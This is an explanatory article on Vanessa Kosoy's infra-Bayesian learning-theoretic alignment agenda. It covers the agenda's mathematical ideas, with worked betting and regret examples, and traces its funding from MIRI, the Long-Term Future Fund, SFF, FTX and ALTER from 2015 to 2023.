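# How the infra-Bayesian learning-theoretic alignment agenda has been funded

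## What the agenda is and what it needs money for

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that reliably pursues what people want from it. The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme that treats alignment as a mathematical problem, using tools from the theory of machine learning. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in Israel who previously worked in software, first set it out in 2018. Its best-known part, infra-Bayesianism, is a theory of learning and decision-making that she developed with Alex Appel. They remain the core of the group. Grants and donations have funded the work, along with government money for one period.

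### What Kosoy hopes to prove

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) describes the goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She told Will Petillo, in an interview for his series *Guardians of Alignment*, that an agent is any system that has goals, learns elaborate models of the world and uses them to plan far ahead. This includes humans, and she wants the theory to cover them because she may need it to define what it means for a machine to learn a person's values.

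With such a theory, a researcher could write down a model of an AI system and its surroundings and prove, inside the model, that the system is aligned. Where a proof is out of reach, a precise conjecture with strong evidence would be enough, roughly as in cryptography. Kosoy says explicitly that a proof would still leave many risks. A provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password, and a proof about an AI design is only as reliable as its assumptions. Some of those assumptions would concern physics or human psychology, and experts in those fields would have to check them. She argues that this is still much better than relying on a chain of heuristic steps, any of which may be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption.

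Petillo asked Kosoy why researchers shouldn't study existing systems and build the theory from the data. She answered that a system may behave one way up to some scale and quite differently beyond it, and that without a theory nobody can tell where the change will come. She also argued that trial and error stops working once a single failure could kill everyone. She thinks theory and experiment should inform each other, but that the theoretical side of alignment has fallen behind.

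The agenda starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, gives more weight to simpler programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, and Kosoy's programme is largely about identifying and repairing its other flaws. AIXI isn't guaranteed to do well in the universe it is actually in. Its rewards depend only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. It also judges how simple a hypothesis is by how short a program can describe the agent's own inputs, while a physicist looks for simplicity in the equations for particles and fields. Kosoy has also sketched an alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI would identify its user as one of the computations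 the universe is running and infer the user's values from that computation. Infra-Bayesianism is one part of the programme, and Kosoy complained in 2023 that people often mistake it for the whole.

If the theory succeeds, its most direct use would be a new kind of AI algorithm designed from the start to have guarantees. Kosoy also told Petillo that a future theory of deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI systems, might combine with hers and support arguments about the systems companies build. If that doesn't happen, engineers could reason by analogy from a simple algorithm with a proof to a practical one that resembles it. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the approach would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. Other researchers doubt that the approach is worth the effort.

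### A bet on a coin

A learning algorithm starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and uses data to find the right one. Most of the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies algorithms that act and collect rewards, assumes that the set includes the true environment. The case where it doesn't is called non-realizability. This is the normal case for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other agents just as complicated, and no agent can hold a full simulation of something bigger than itself. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, the calculation never ends.

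The standard theory of rational belief, Bayesianism, does not handle this well. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, Kosoy said that such an agent in effect holds a dogma, because it assigns probability one to the world being simple enough for the agent to compute. If the dogma is false, the theorems that guarantee its predictions will converge on the truth no longer apply.

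A simple bet shows how a Bayesian and an infra-Bayesian decide differently. A player can take a sure payoff of 0.45 or bet on a coin that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. The player knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. A Bayesian has to reduce this range to one number. With a uniform prior, which treats every chance in the range as equally likely, that number is the average, 0.55, so the Bayesian takes the bet. An infra-Bayesian keeps the whole range and values each option at its lowest expected payoff. For the bet that is 0.4, which is less than 0.45, so the infra-Bayesian declines.

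On a single toss, it is hard to say that either of them is wrong. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the cautious player gives up 0.15. The argument for caution gets stronger when the coin may not be fixed. Suppose the dealer owns two coins, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and one with a 0.7 chance, and tosses the first whenever the player bets and the second whenever the player sits out. The player sees every toss. All of the Bayesian's hypotheses describe one coin with a fixed bias, so none of them is true. Its estimate of the chance falls while it bets and rises while it sits out, and settles around 0.45, where the two options look equal. To stay there, it has to bet on five tosses in every six, since 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.7 = 0.45. It then earns 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.45, or about 0.408 a toss, and more data doesn't improve this. The infra-Bayesian assumes only that the chance on every toss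 lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. That is true of this dealer, and the infra-Bayesian collects 0.45 a toss by sitting out.

The general theory replaces the range with a set of probability distributions over everything that might happen. The set must be convex, meaning a mixture of any two members is also a member. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected payoff across the set is highest. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel, who writes as Diffractor, and Kosoy call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case Murphy. Using a set allows a hypothesis to be partial. For example, "Every second digit of this sequence is zero" corresponds to the set of all distributions in which those digits are zero. An agent can learn this pattern and benefit from it even if the remaining digits follow no computable rule.

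The agent can also hold several sets at once and give each a weight, so its most pessimistic hypothesis doesn't alone determine its choice. Kosoy explained to Filan that the value of an action is then the weighted average of its worst cases across the sets. If the agent puts half the weight on the range from 0.4 to 0.7 and half on a range from 0.6 to 0.7, the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the agent now takes it.

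Economists and decision theorists already used sets of probabilities, under the name of imprecise probability, and Kosoy told Filan that the main novelty was connecting them with reinforcement learning. Most of the difficulty came from working out how to update a set when evidence arrives.

Appel and Kosoy illustrate it with a fair coin. The player sees how it lands and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments is real. In the first, the player earns 1 for naming the side that is showing and 0 otherwise. In the second, a coin that lands tails pays 0.5 whatever the player says, while a coin that lands heads pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the plan with the best worst case is to say "tails" regardless, which earns 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Naming the true side earns 1 in the first but only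 0.25 in the second. Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the player just updates each environment separately, the two answers look equally good, because each pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the player no longer has a reason to stick to the plan. The solution is to keep track, for each environment, of what the player would have expected to earn had the coin landed the other way. With that number included, "tails" again has the better worst case. In the formal theory, the agent works with sets of pairs, each made up of a rescaled probability distribution and one such number.

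Appel set out to write a short summary of some scattered posts by Kosoy. The details did not work, and Kosoy then found a more general construction. The job took five months. By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled out the proofs and wrote everything up.

The theory also handles a family of puzzles long studied at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on the mathematics of AI risk well before the deep-learning boom. In Newcomb's problem, a near-perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to also take a second box containing $1,000. Players who take one box almost always get $1,000,000, yet some standard theories of rational choice recommend taking both. Kosoy sees this as another case of non-realizability,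 because the predictor simulates the agent and so the agent cannot simulate the predictor. Her solution is a hypothesis that allows the predictor to write down anything and assigns an infinite payoff to any outcome in which the prediction turns out false. A false prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as though the predictor will be right and takes one box. Kosoy conceded to Filan that this approach fails in a version with a transparent box whose contents depend on what the player would do on seeing it full.

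### Why a regret bound is the thing to aim for

Regret is how much less a learner earns than some benchmark policy. Over 1,000 tosses against the dealer with two coins, a player who always declines earns 450 and the Bayesian earns about 408, so the Bayesian's regret is about 42. After 10,000 tosses it is about 417, and regret that grows in proportion to the length of the game is a sign that the learner has stopped learning.

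A regret bound is a theorem that puts a ceiling on regret in every environment in a stated class. A bound is useful only if the ceiling rises more slowly than the number of rounds. If it rises with the square root, for instance, a learner that may lose up to 10 over 100 rounds may lose up to 100 over 10,000, so the maximum loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. When each hypothesis is a set of distributions, the natural benchmark is the best payoff that any policy could guarantee across the whole set. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later series of posts that rebuilds the theory step by step, covers the corresponding regret under the name infra-regret.

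Kosoy wants results of this form for several reasons. By her definition, an agent has learned a fact when it acts as well as it could given that fact, so a regret bound shows what an agent can learn and how much data it needs. Anyone who expects an AI to learn human values has to know whether it can do so from the available information and within a practical time. She also values a guarantee for each environment more than good performance averaged over many imaginary universes, since people live in only one. Finally, if the payoff in the theorem is what the user cares about, a regret bound limits how much the user can lose.

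Such theorems are hard to get for realistic agents, partly because of what Kosoy calls traps, actions that nobody can undo. For example, action A might lead to a permanently good state and action B to a permanently bad one in one environment, while the reverse is true in another. A learner that does not know which environment it is in may get stuck in the bad state after its first move, so no algorithm has a useful regret bound that covers both. Passwords are another obstacle. An environment that gives a reward only after the agent types the right string of 20 binary digits has a very short description, but the agent may need about a million attempts. A bound that depended only on how simple the environment is and how quickly the agent can get from one state to another would therefore be false. Researchers have to find assumptions that rule out such cases but still leave a class of environments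 that resembles the real world.

In 2021 Kosoy told Filan that the group had concrete bounds for some toy settings and wanted them for more interesting ones. Kosoy's master's thesis and a paper with Appel as first author presented formal results of that sort in 2024 and 2025.

### Where the money goes

Nearly all of the agenda's money goes toward people. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors to pay for a third researcher for about a year. She listed salary, employment costs, administrative overhead and conference travel, but no computing costs. She put the group's spending over the previous year at about $400,000.

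The line is missing because of the method. Kosoy argued to Petillo that algorithms are mathematical objects, so a researcher can study them without first collecting data, as a physicist would have to. She also mentioned a long-term plan for an experimental team that would work closely with her, which would presumably need a different budget. For now, the costs are those of a small mathematics group that has to pay its own overheads.

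The group lacks qualified people. *Learning-Theoretic Agenda Reading List*, a self-study guide for would-be contributors, covers research papers on regret bounds in reinforcement learning and then decision theory. Few people know both subjects. Kosoy's plan for the third researcher included a period of training, and she named finding nobody suitable and hiring somebody who turned out not to be skilled enough among the most likely ways for the project to fail.

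Kosoy thinks that more people would mean more progress. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that adding researchers to an existing alignment programme helps little. Kosoy replied in 2023 that her programme had many problems people could work on in parallel, and a later review comment under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* repeats that competent researchers are scarcer than open problems. If that is right, the group can use extra money only as fast as it can find and train mathematicians able to prove infra-Bayesian regret bounds, which would take much longer than increasing the budget.

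The agenda produces little that can be sold, since its papers, forum posts and recorded lectures are free. The work closest to having commercial potential studies how learning algorithms exploit the fact that the world is made of parts. Kosoy says it might lead to competitive new algorithms with strong guarantees, but that is a distant hope. She is also wary of sharing the kind of knowledge an investor would pay for. When her conversation with Petillo turned to what might make AI more powerful, she declined to speculate because she did not think it would be good for that information to circulate. A university can provide part of the funding. Kosoy is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, and describes her doctoral research and her work for the agenda's research group as the same work. But a doctoral position does not pay for collaborators or new hires, so for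 those the agenda's group depends on people willing to fund basic research with no return to themselves.

Their money can come in several forms, which differ in who makes the decision and how long the recipient can count on the income. An institute may pay a researcher a stipend, a regular sum for working on questions of interest to the institute. A fund may make a grant to an individual, typically to cover living costs for a fixed term, after which the researcher has to apply again. A charity that receives a grant can employ staff and may be free to move the money between projects, unless the donor has earmarked it for one of them. In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals budgets to make grants at their own discretion, so who gets funded depends a good deal on whom those individuals know. In fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives donations for a project that is not itself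 a charity, handles the administration and usually keeps a percentage. Under a government contract, a public body pays for a specified piece of work, normally with a timetable and progress reports.

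## To 2020: support from MIRI and the first Long-Term Future Fund grant

The earliest known funding for Kosoy's alignment research came from MIRI. She was a research associate there by 2015 and still held the position when she and Appel published the first infra-Bayesianism posts in August 2020. That November, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many to individuals, gave her $100,000. No public figure shows what MIRI paid her before then, or what anyone paid Appel.

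### From software to alignment research

Kosoy came to the field from industry, without a doctorate. MIRI's *Our Team* page lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Tel Aviv University and a job as an algorithm engineer at Epicycle Technologies. Kosoy wrote in a forum comment that she had spent 16 years in industry, including management jobs and, briefly, a startup of her own.

Filan told his listeners in March 2021 that she had begun alignment research about five years earlier, which would be 2016. She must have started slightly sooner, because MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits her with significant contributions in 2015. Filan also said that she was now working on alignment full-time, but not when she had switched. She could have held the MIRI position alongside a job in software. Ramana Kumar, for instance, was based at the AI company DeepMind when MIRI described him as one of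 its research associates.

### What a research associate did

Until 2015, MIRI's research associates were mostly unpaid collaborators whose involvement varied widely. MIRI made the role a paid one after raising $632,011 that summer in its largest fundraiser up to then. It described the new associates as researchers based at other institutions who spent significant amounts of time on research projects for MIRI. Kosoy was one of seven people it named as having contributed in the role during 2015. A year later, MIRI (2016) reported seven technical research staff, plus six associates and interns, on an annual budget of about $1.75 million.

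The associates mainly did mathematics and wrote it up. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, for example, worked on what kinds of reasoning a system can do about itself, and Stuart Armstrong worked on how to build agents that don't resist correction. Much of this work appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public discussion site that MIRI launched in 2015. MIRI's researchers and collaborators published 139 posts there in its first year.

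Some associates later joined MIRI's staff, including Scott Garrabrant in December 2015 and Benson-Tilsen in June 2017. Abram Demski also joined later. Kosoy did not join the staff. She disclosed on the forum that, as an associate, she received funding from MIRI but was not an employee and was not privy to its internal operation or secrets.

In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), MIRI announced a new research programme whose results it would keep private by default. Its tax return for that year describes the programme only in very general terms, such as a search for new low-level foundations for optimization. Kosoy published her own agenda the same year and continued to post her results publicly. In the comment that contains her disclosure, she wrote that MIRI's secrecy had seemed questionable to her for some time, and that she wished its supporters knew more about how it worked.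 MIRI continued to list her as an associate long afterwards, so its support doesn't seem to have depended on her going along with the policy.

Kosoy shared many of MIRI's questions. One was embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the physical world. The usual reinforcement learning model includes an agent's input and output but leaves out the machine the agent runs on. Another was reflection, or how an agent can reason about itself and its own improvement. Kosoy told Filan that both problems run into non-realizability and that infra-Bayesianism could help with both. MIRI was therefore paying an outsider to try a different method on problems it already thought important, which probably helps explain why it backed her years before any other known funder.

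### How much MIRI paid

American charities have to file a yearly tax return that names their officers and best-paid employees. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's returns, which don't list pay for Kosoy or Appel. That is to be expected for an associate who wasn't an employee, and it doesn't show that MIRI paid them little.

The return for 2018, which Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* reproduces in more detail, allows a rough estimate of the most MIRI could have paid Kosoy that year. She was based in Israel and was not an employee, so MIRI would most likely have paid her through a foreign grant or a contract. MIRI spent $30,900 on foreign grants in total and reported paying no independent contractor more than $100,000, so those are the upper limits for a grant and a contract respectively. This is an inference from a single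 year's totals, and her actual pay may have been well below either limit.

MIRI's 2015 review lists one grant for a particular associate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then funding AI safety research, had given $36,750 for Kumar to study self-reference in a theorem-proving program, and MIRI administered the grant. Because this was outside money for a specific project, it is little evidence of what MIRI paid its associates from its own funds. Those funds came from many donors, including Open Philanthropy, which recommended $3.75 million over three years in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

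### Who supported Appel

Even less is known about what funded Appel's share of the five months' work on the infra-Bayesianism posts. MIRI didn't name Appel among its associates in 2015, and its December 2024 team page doesn't list Appel either. Filan introduced Appel only as Kosoy's co-author.

MIRI could still have paid Appel, since the team page shows only one date and the tax returns don't break down grants and contract fees by recipient. Appel might equally have had another job or lived on savings. The cost of the original work on infra-Bayesianism can't be determined without knowing how Appel was supported and how much Kosoy's stipend was.

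### The grant of November 2020

The LTFF's grant is much better documented, because the fund published the amounts and its managers' reasons. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), the $100,000 was for Kosoy's independent research on "creating a mathematical theory of AGI and AGI alignment", based on Kosoy's agenda. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can. The fund's report doesn't mention Appel or infra-Bayesianism, although Kosoy and Appel had published their posts only three months earlier.

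This was apparently Kosoy's first grant from the LTFF, since the write-up mentions no earlier one. In the same round, the fund made its second grant to a student summer programme, and that write-up mentioned the first grant and quoted from the earlier report. Some LTFF money may already have reached Kosoy indirectly, since the fund also donated to MIRI. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists donations from the fund totalling $788,994 but gives no dates.

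Applications had tripled since the previous round, and the managers gave high scores to twice as many as before. The fund made ten regular grants and one outside the normal cycle.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Manager who wrote the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | Mathematical theory of AGI and its alignment | Oliver Habryka |
| David Bernard | up to $55,000 | How well people can forecast the impact of an action | Oliver Habryka |
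| Lee Sharkey | $44,668 | Monitoring the internal processes of AI agents | Asya Bergal |
| Nuño Sempere | $41,337 | Independent research on forecasting and the long-term future | Matt Wage |
| Anonymous | up to $40,000 | A doctoral student's career in AI safety | Adam Gleave |
| CaSPAR | $32,660 | Workshops for university students | Oliver Habryka |
| Nick Hollman | $24,000 | AI in the judiciary | Helen Toner |
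| Mrinank Sharma | $9,798 | Effects of COVID-19 restrictions | Asya Bergal |
| Sam Clarke | $4,455 | Moving costs for a research assistant | Helen Toner |
| Maximilian Negele | $3,579 | How long institutions last | Matt Wage |
| Richard Ngo (off-cycle) | up to $150,000 | Doctorate comparing human intelligence and AGI | Asya Bergal |

Kosoy's grant was the largest of the ten, nearly twice the next one and about 28% of their combined value. Ngo's grant, which was not one of the ten, was larger, but it covered three years of tuition and living costs, or at most $50,000 a year. The fund didn't say how long Kosoy's grant was meant to last. If it was for one year, she received more than twice as much as Sempere or Sharkey, who were each funded for about a year of research. Both were much earlier in their careers than she was.

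The $100,000 grant was modest compared with what MIRI paid Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers ($149,942), and Nate Soares, its executive director ($129,935), in 2020. But it was probably not Kosoy's only income. Her forum profile later named both MIRI and the LTFF as supporters, and Petillo introduced her the same way, so the grant seems to have added to MIRI's funding instead of replacing it.

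### How Habryka judged work he did not fully understand

Habryka wrote that he was more excited about this grant than any other in the round. He also admitted that he had not had the chance to understand the agenda fully and had relied mainly on references. The fund showed grantees its write-ups before publishing them, which gives managers a reason to soften criticism, but Habryka kept this admission about the limits of his own knowledge.

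The references came from researchers at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and from a few independent researchers. Habryka called them strongly positive. He said that not everyone thought Kosoy's direction was the most promising in alignment, but almost everyone agreed that it was worth pursuing and that she should have the money to do so. That is a sensible standard for a fund that spreads fairly small sums over many projects, but it would be a weaker argument for a funder who had to choose one theoretical programme and pay for a whole team.

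The value of the references depends on who gave them. MIRI's researchers were among the few people able to follow the mathematics, and they may well have been right about Kosoy. But their support wasn't a fully independent check, because MIRI was already paying her and they had been working on some of the same problems. Habryka didn't name the referees or say how closely they had read her proofs. The LTFF gave donors more information in the case of the anonymous doctoral student. Worried about accountability, it asked Rohin Shah, a well-known safety researcher with no ties to the fund, for an outside review. It named him and reported his main concern, that the student might leave the field after graduating.

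Habryka did know some of her other work. He said he had benefited from her research on quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, so that a mistake in the scoring does less damage. He also knew her research on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what an agent wants from its behavior. He praised her comments on other people's research, including her reviews of articles for the forum LessWrong's yearly retrospective. By his count, she had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the AI Alignment Forum.

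This is a reasonable way for a non-specialist to judge a theorist. Someone who can't assess a new theory can still see whether its author makes good points about subjects they both understand, and years of posts are decent evidence that Kosoy would keep working. But an excellent critic can still choose a research programme that fails. Habryka's reasons don't show whether Kosoy could get useful regret bounds for realistic agents, which is what the agenda most needs. Bergal was in a better position with Ngo because she could directly judge the kind of work she was paying for. She had read his long report on the risks of AGI and thought it was the best explanation she knew of why AGI might threaten humanity's survival.

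Habryka was enthusiastic partly because he saw few alternatives. He thought technical work on AI risk was among the most valuable things to fund, but he had struggled to find researchers he was excited about, and he believed that most people who tried the subject made little progress. Kosoy seemed to him to be working on the central problems and opening a path that others could follow. With so few such candidates, a fund could lose more by rejecting one than by spending $100,000 on a theory that proved useless.

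Kosoy knew that her work was hard to assess. In a later comment, she wrote that readers had trouble with everything substantive she produced. She had decided to write full posts only when she had substantial new mathematics, with rare exceptions. This was partly so that people who couldn't follow her informal reasoning could at least check the definitions and proofs, though she said few did.

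## 2021 to 2022: ALTER is founded and FTX money comes and goes

The LTFF's $100,000 supported Kosoy's own research but didn't give her an organization that could hire anyone else. In 2022 she gained that through the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit that David Manheim had begun to set up in 2021. Weeks after ALTER incorporated, money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX allowed Kosoy to advertise for a mathematician. FTX collapsed in November 2022. ALTER later returned most of the FTX money and had to look for other funding for work on the agenda.

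### Why a charity in Israel helped

A funder can support one researcher with a personal grant, but hiring a second requires an employer to sign a contract, run a payroll and account for the money. Kosoy would have had to do all this on top of her research. A registered Israeli charity can employ people locally and hold grants from several donors at once. Charitable funds also tend to find it easier to give to charities than to individuals. In late 2021, for example, the LTFF referred a $50,000 grant for the alignment researcher John Wentworth to a private funder. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022) explains that his research was so open-ended that it might have included work a charity could not pay for.

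Manheim works on policy for catastrophic risks, especially from disease and AI, and was a visiting lecturer at the Technion. ALTER grew out of Effective Altruism Israel, the local branch of a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. ALTER incorporated in March 2022, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *How FTX’s implosion is costing Israel’s effective altruism movement*.

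The first start-up money came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which is part of EA Funds, like the LTFF, and pays for projects that support the movement itself. The LTFF then gave Manheim $70,000 for six months' salary, to continue his work on biological risks and policy and to set up the organization. Oliver Habryka, who had written the case for Kosoy's grant a year earlier, also handled this one. He said he hadn't looked at it in great depth. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had wanted to work with Manheim but could not pay him, and Habryka took its interest as sufficient evidence for the grant. His write-up doesn't mention Kosoy's agenda.

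The Infrastructure Fund probably contributed little. The EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, an encyclopedia-style entry that Manheim last edited in May 2024, gives a total of "over $150,000" from EA Funds. That total seems to include an earlier $80,000 grant to Manheim from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), because an older version of the entry gave the total as over $80,000 before someone added the $70,000 grant. The two LTFF grants add up to exactly $150,000, so the Infrastructure Fund's share would be only the amount above that. The LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) describes the $80,000 as a grant for research on how different risks from AI fit together, so it wasn't start-up money.

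### What else ALTER does

Most of ALTER's activities have nothing to do with infra-Bayesianism. It has long tried to get the Israeli government to require iodine in table salt. ALTER estimates that iodine deficiency lowers the IQ of the median child born in Israel by four points, and adding iodine costs about two cents per child per year. ALTER has also encouraged Israel to take part in the Biological Weapons Convention, which Israel has not joined, and studied how the country could detect new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample.

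ALTER's work on AI is also broader than Kosoy's agenda. On 19 October 2022, ALTER and the Center for Humanities and AI, a joint centre of the University of Haifa and the Technion, held the *AI Safety Israel Conference* to interest Israeli academics in AI safety. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI. ALTER found its first AI safety fellow, Ram Rachum, through the conference. He studies cooperation and deception among AI systems. ALTER also helped start a local introductory course and published work on AI policy.

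Kosoy sat on ALTER's board. The *ALTER Israel end of 2023 update* (2023) lists her as one of six existing members, alongside Ezra Hausdorff, the chief executive of Effective Altruism Israel, and announces two more. She had a say in the charity that hired people for her agenda, but Manheim ran it and most of its projects were not hers. So a grant to ALTER funded the learning-theoretic agenda only if the donor earmarked money for it or ALTER chose to spend some of its general funds on it.

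### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $400,000

The largest grant of this period was for general support and came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In SFF's method, called the S-process, several recommenders read the applications, and each states how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. For instance, a charity's first $10,000 may pay for its only researcher, while its tenth $10,000 pays for a nicer office. The money is then allocated in small steps, each going to the applicant for whom the next dollar has the highest stated value, until it runs out.

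In this invented example, there is $50,000 to divide between two charities in steps of $10,000. The only recommender values Charity A's successive steps at 12, 9, 5 and 1, and Charity B's at 8, 6, 4 and 2.

| Step | Value of the next $10,000 to A | Value of the next $10,000 to B | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | A |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | B |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | B |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | A |

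Charity A gets $30,000 and Charity B gets $20,000. If the recommender ranked the two charities and paid the better one until the money ran out, A would get everything, including a fourth step worth only 1.

An applicant's award depends on both how good the recommenders think it is and how much money they think it still needs. Suppose A already has $20,000 from another donor. Its two most valuable steps are then paid for, so its next $10,000 is worth 5. B now gets the first two steps, A the third and B the last two, so A ends up with $10,000 and B with $40,000.

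In its round for the first half of 2022 (SFF-2022-H1), SFF recommended $400,000 for ALTER. ALTER planned to use the money for future conferences and as a reserve for expanding when it found a good opportunity. eJewishPhilanthropy later put ALTER's annual budget at roughly $288,000, so the grant would have covered about 17 months of spending. The recommenders may have liked ALTER's work on Kosoy's agenda, but the grant was not earmarked for it and doesn't show how much they would have given for that work alone.

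### The FTX money

FTX was then one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. The FTX Future Fund, part of the company's charitable foundation, funded projects it thought would improve humanity's long-term prospects. It made two awards to ALTER. One was to cover most of ALTER's operations for 18 months, including policy work, conferences and smaller grants that ALTER would make to others. The other was a regrant for hiring a researcher to work on Kosoy's agenda.

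Kosoy advertised for a mathematician on 19 April 2022. By June a candidate had accepted ALTER's offer, with a start date in September or October.

The regrant was the first grant known to have paid for someone other than Kosoy to work on the agenda full-time. The money came from the Future Fund, a very large funder, but a single regrantor who believed in Kosoy could have been enough to secure it. The grant therefore doesn't show that the Future Fund's own staff had studied the mathematics and decided to back it.

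The size of the regrant is uncertain. The EA Forum entry lists $320,000 from the Future Fund, citing a single listing on the funder's website. Because ALTER treated the regrant as separate, the $320,000 was most likely the operating grant alone, in which case the size of the regrant is not public. But the entry presents the $320,000 as everything ALTER received from the Future Fund, so that total could include the regrant too.

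The press report doesn't settle the question. eJewishPhilanthropy wrote that the FTX Foundation had given ALTER about 1 million shekels, or $288,000. Rounding is a simpler explanation for the missing $32,000 than the regrant, since $32,000 would be very little for a mathematician's salary. At the article's exchange rate, $320,000 is about 1.11 million shekels, which a reporter could easily round to a million. The article also said the donation was for iodized salt, which was one of ALTER's policy projects, but the operating grant covered far more.

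### The collapse and what ALTER gave back

FTX failed in November 2022 after the discovery of an $8 billion shortfall, and American prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud. ALTER had already received the donation, which was about as large as its annual budget. The following month, Manheim told eJewishPhilanthropy that he expected to have to return the money and was treating it as lost. He thought it would be wrong to keep it, since it could help compensate the people FTX had defrauded. He said the charity was safe but had stopped work on several projects because it no longer had the funds.

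ALTER moved the unspent money to a separate account and waited to see what would happen in the bankruptcy. Reaching an agreement took about a year, and by December 2023 ALTER had settled with the FTX Debtors, the bankrupt companies recovering assets for FTX's creditors. The settlement allowed it to return everything it had not used. ALTER kept roughly a third of what it called the initial grant, because it had spent or committed that part before the bankruptcy. If the initial grant was the $320,000, ALTER kept about $107,000 and returned about $213,000. This would fit the EA Forum entry, which says ALTER returned most of the Future Fund's money.

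The collapse also made it hard for ALTER to collect money from other funders. Because ALTER had accepted an FTX grant, its Israeli bank blocked payments to it from international organizations. In January 2023 it still could not access other grants it had already been awarded, and it was considering a loan from Effective Altruism Israel. The *ALTER Israel 2023 mid year update* (2023), from June, describes the problem as largely resolved. Using a local charity had made it easier to hire in Israel, but it also made the agenda's money for staff depend on one small organization and its bank.

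ALTER scaled back its plans as a result. In June 2022 it had expected its funding to last through 2024, and possibly longer. By January 2023 it expected the money to last only until the end of that year, and only if the delayed grants arrived. It also warned that it could do less to support additional work.

### Who did the work, and who paid

The mathematician was Vadim Weinstein, who was working with Kosoy by the end of 2022. ALTER was then trying to replace his FTX funding and reported strong interest from potential donors, but it hadn't finalized anything. The commitments that ALTER could honour from the FTX money may have included part of his salary. There is no public account of who paid him after the collapse, or of exactly when he left.

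In its June 2023 update, ALTER called the hire "not as successful as hoped" and said it was looking for a new researcher. It didn't explain what went wrong, but the changes it planned suggest that supervision was part of the problem. Kosoy intended to spend more time guiding the next person and to hire only once she understood what concrete work a candidate planned to do. ALTER also wanted a research manager but had no money for one and thought a suitable candidate would be hard to find. Even if FTX had not collapsed, the $320,000 grant would not have solved these problems by itself.

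By then, the winner of a donor lottery had promised to replace the FTX funding for the position itself. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where the whole pool goes. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool has a one-in-twenty chance of directing all $100,000. The winner then has a reason to research the options carefully, which would hardly be worth the effort for $5,000. ALTER did not publish the winner's name or the amount. As with the regrant, one person with control of a budget seems to have made the decision.

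A new project in the United States, with AshGro as its fiscal sponsor, took over this replacement money from ALTER. The project was formally independent of ALTER and could fund researchers outside Israel. By December 2023 it had hired Gergely Szucs. He was finishing work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, the part of the theory that describes an agent as something the physical universe computes, and tentatively planned to study regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning next.

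Appel had joined the same project by May 2024. In *ALTER Israel*, Manheim (2024) describes it as a sister project called ALTER-US and says its work was being separated more fully from ALTER. Appel, who wrote up infra-Bayesianism in 2020, thus had a documented job on the agenda almost four years later, though other funders may have supported Appel in the meantime.

### A $50,000 prize that nobody won

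ALTER also tried to find researchers through a competition. In September 2022, two months before FTX failed, *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* (Kosoy, 2022) offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda by 1 October 2023. Kosoy wrote that her main reason for the prize was to hire people, and that ALTER would consider hiring a winner who wanted a research job there.

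The eligible topics covered much of the programme. Entrants could study her mathematical definition of intelligence, model how an AI might learn a person's values, or work on traps (irreversible actions). They could also study what happens when many learning agents play games against each other, and how far infra-Bayesianism helps with the resulting non-realizability.

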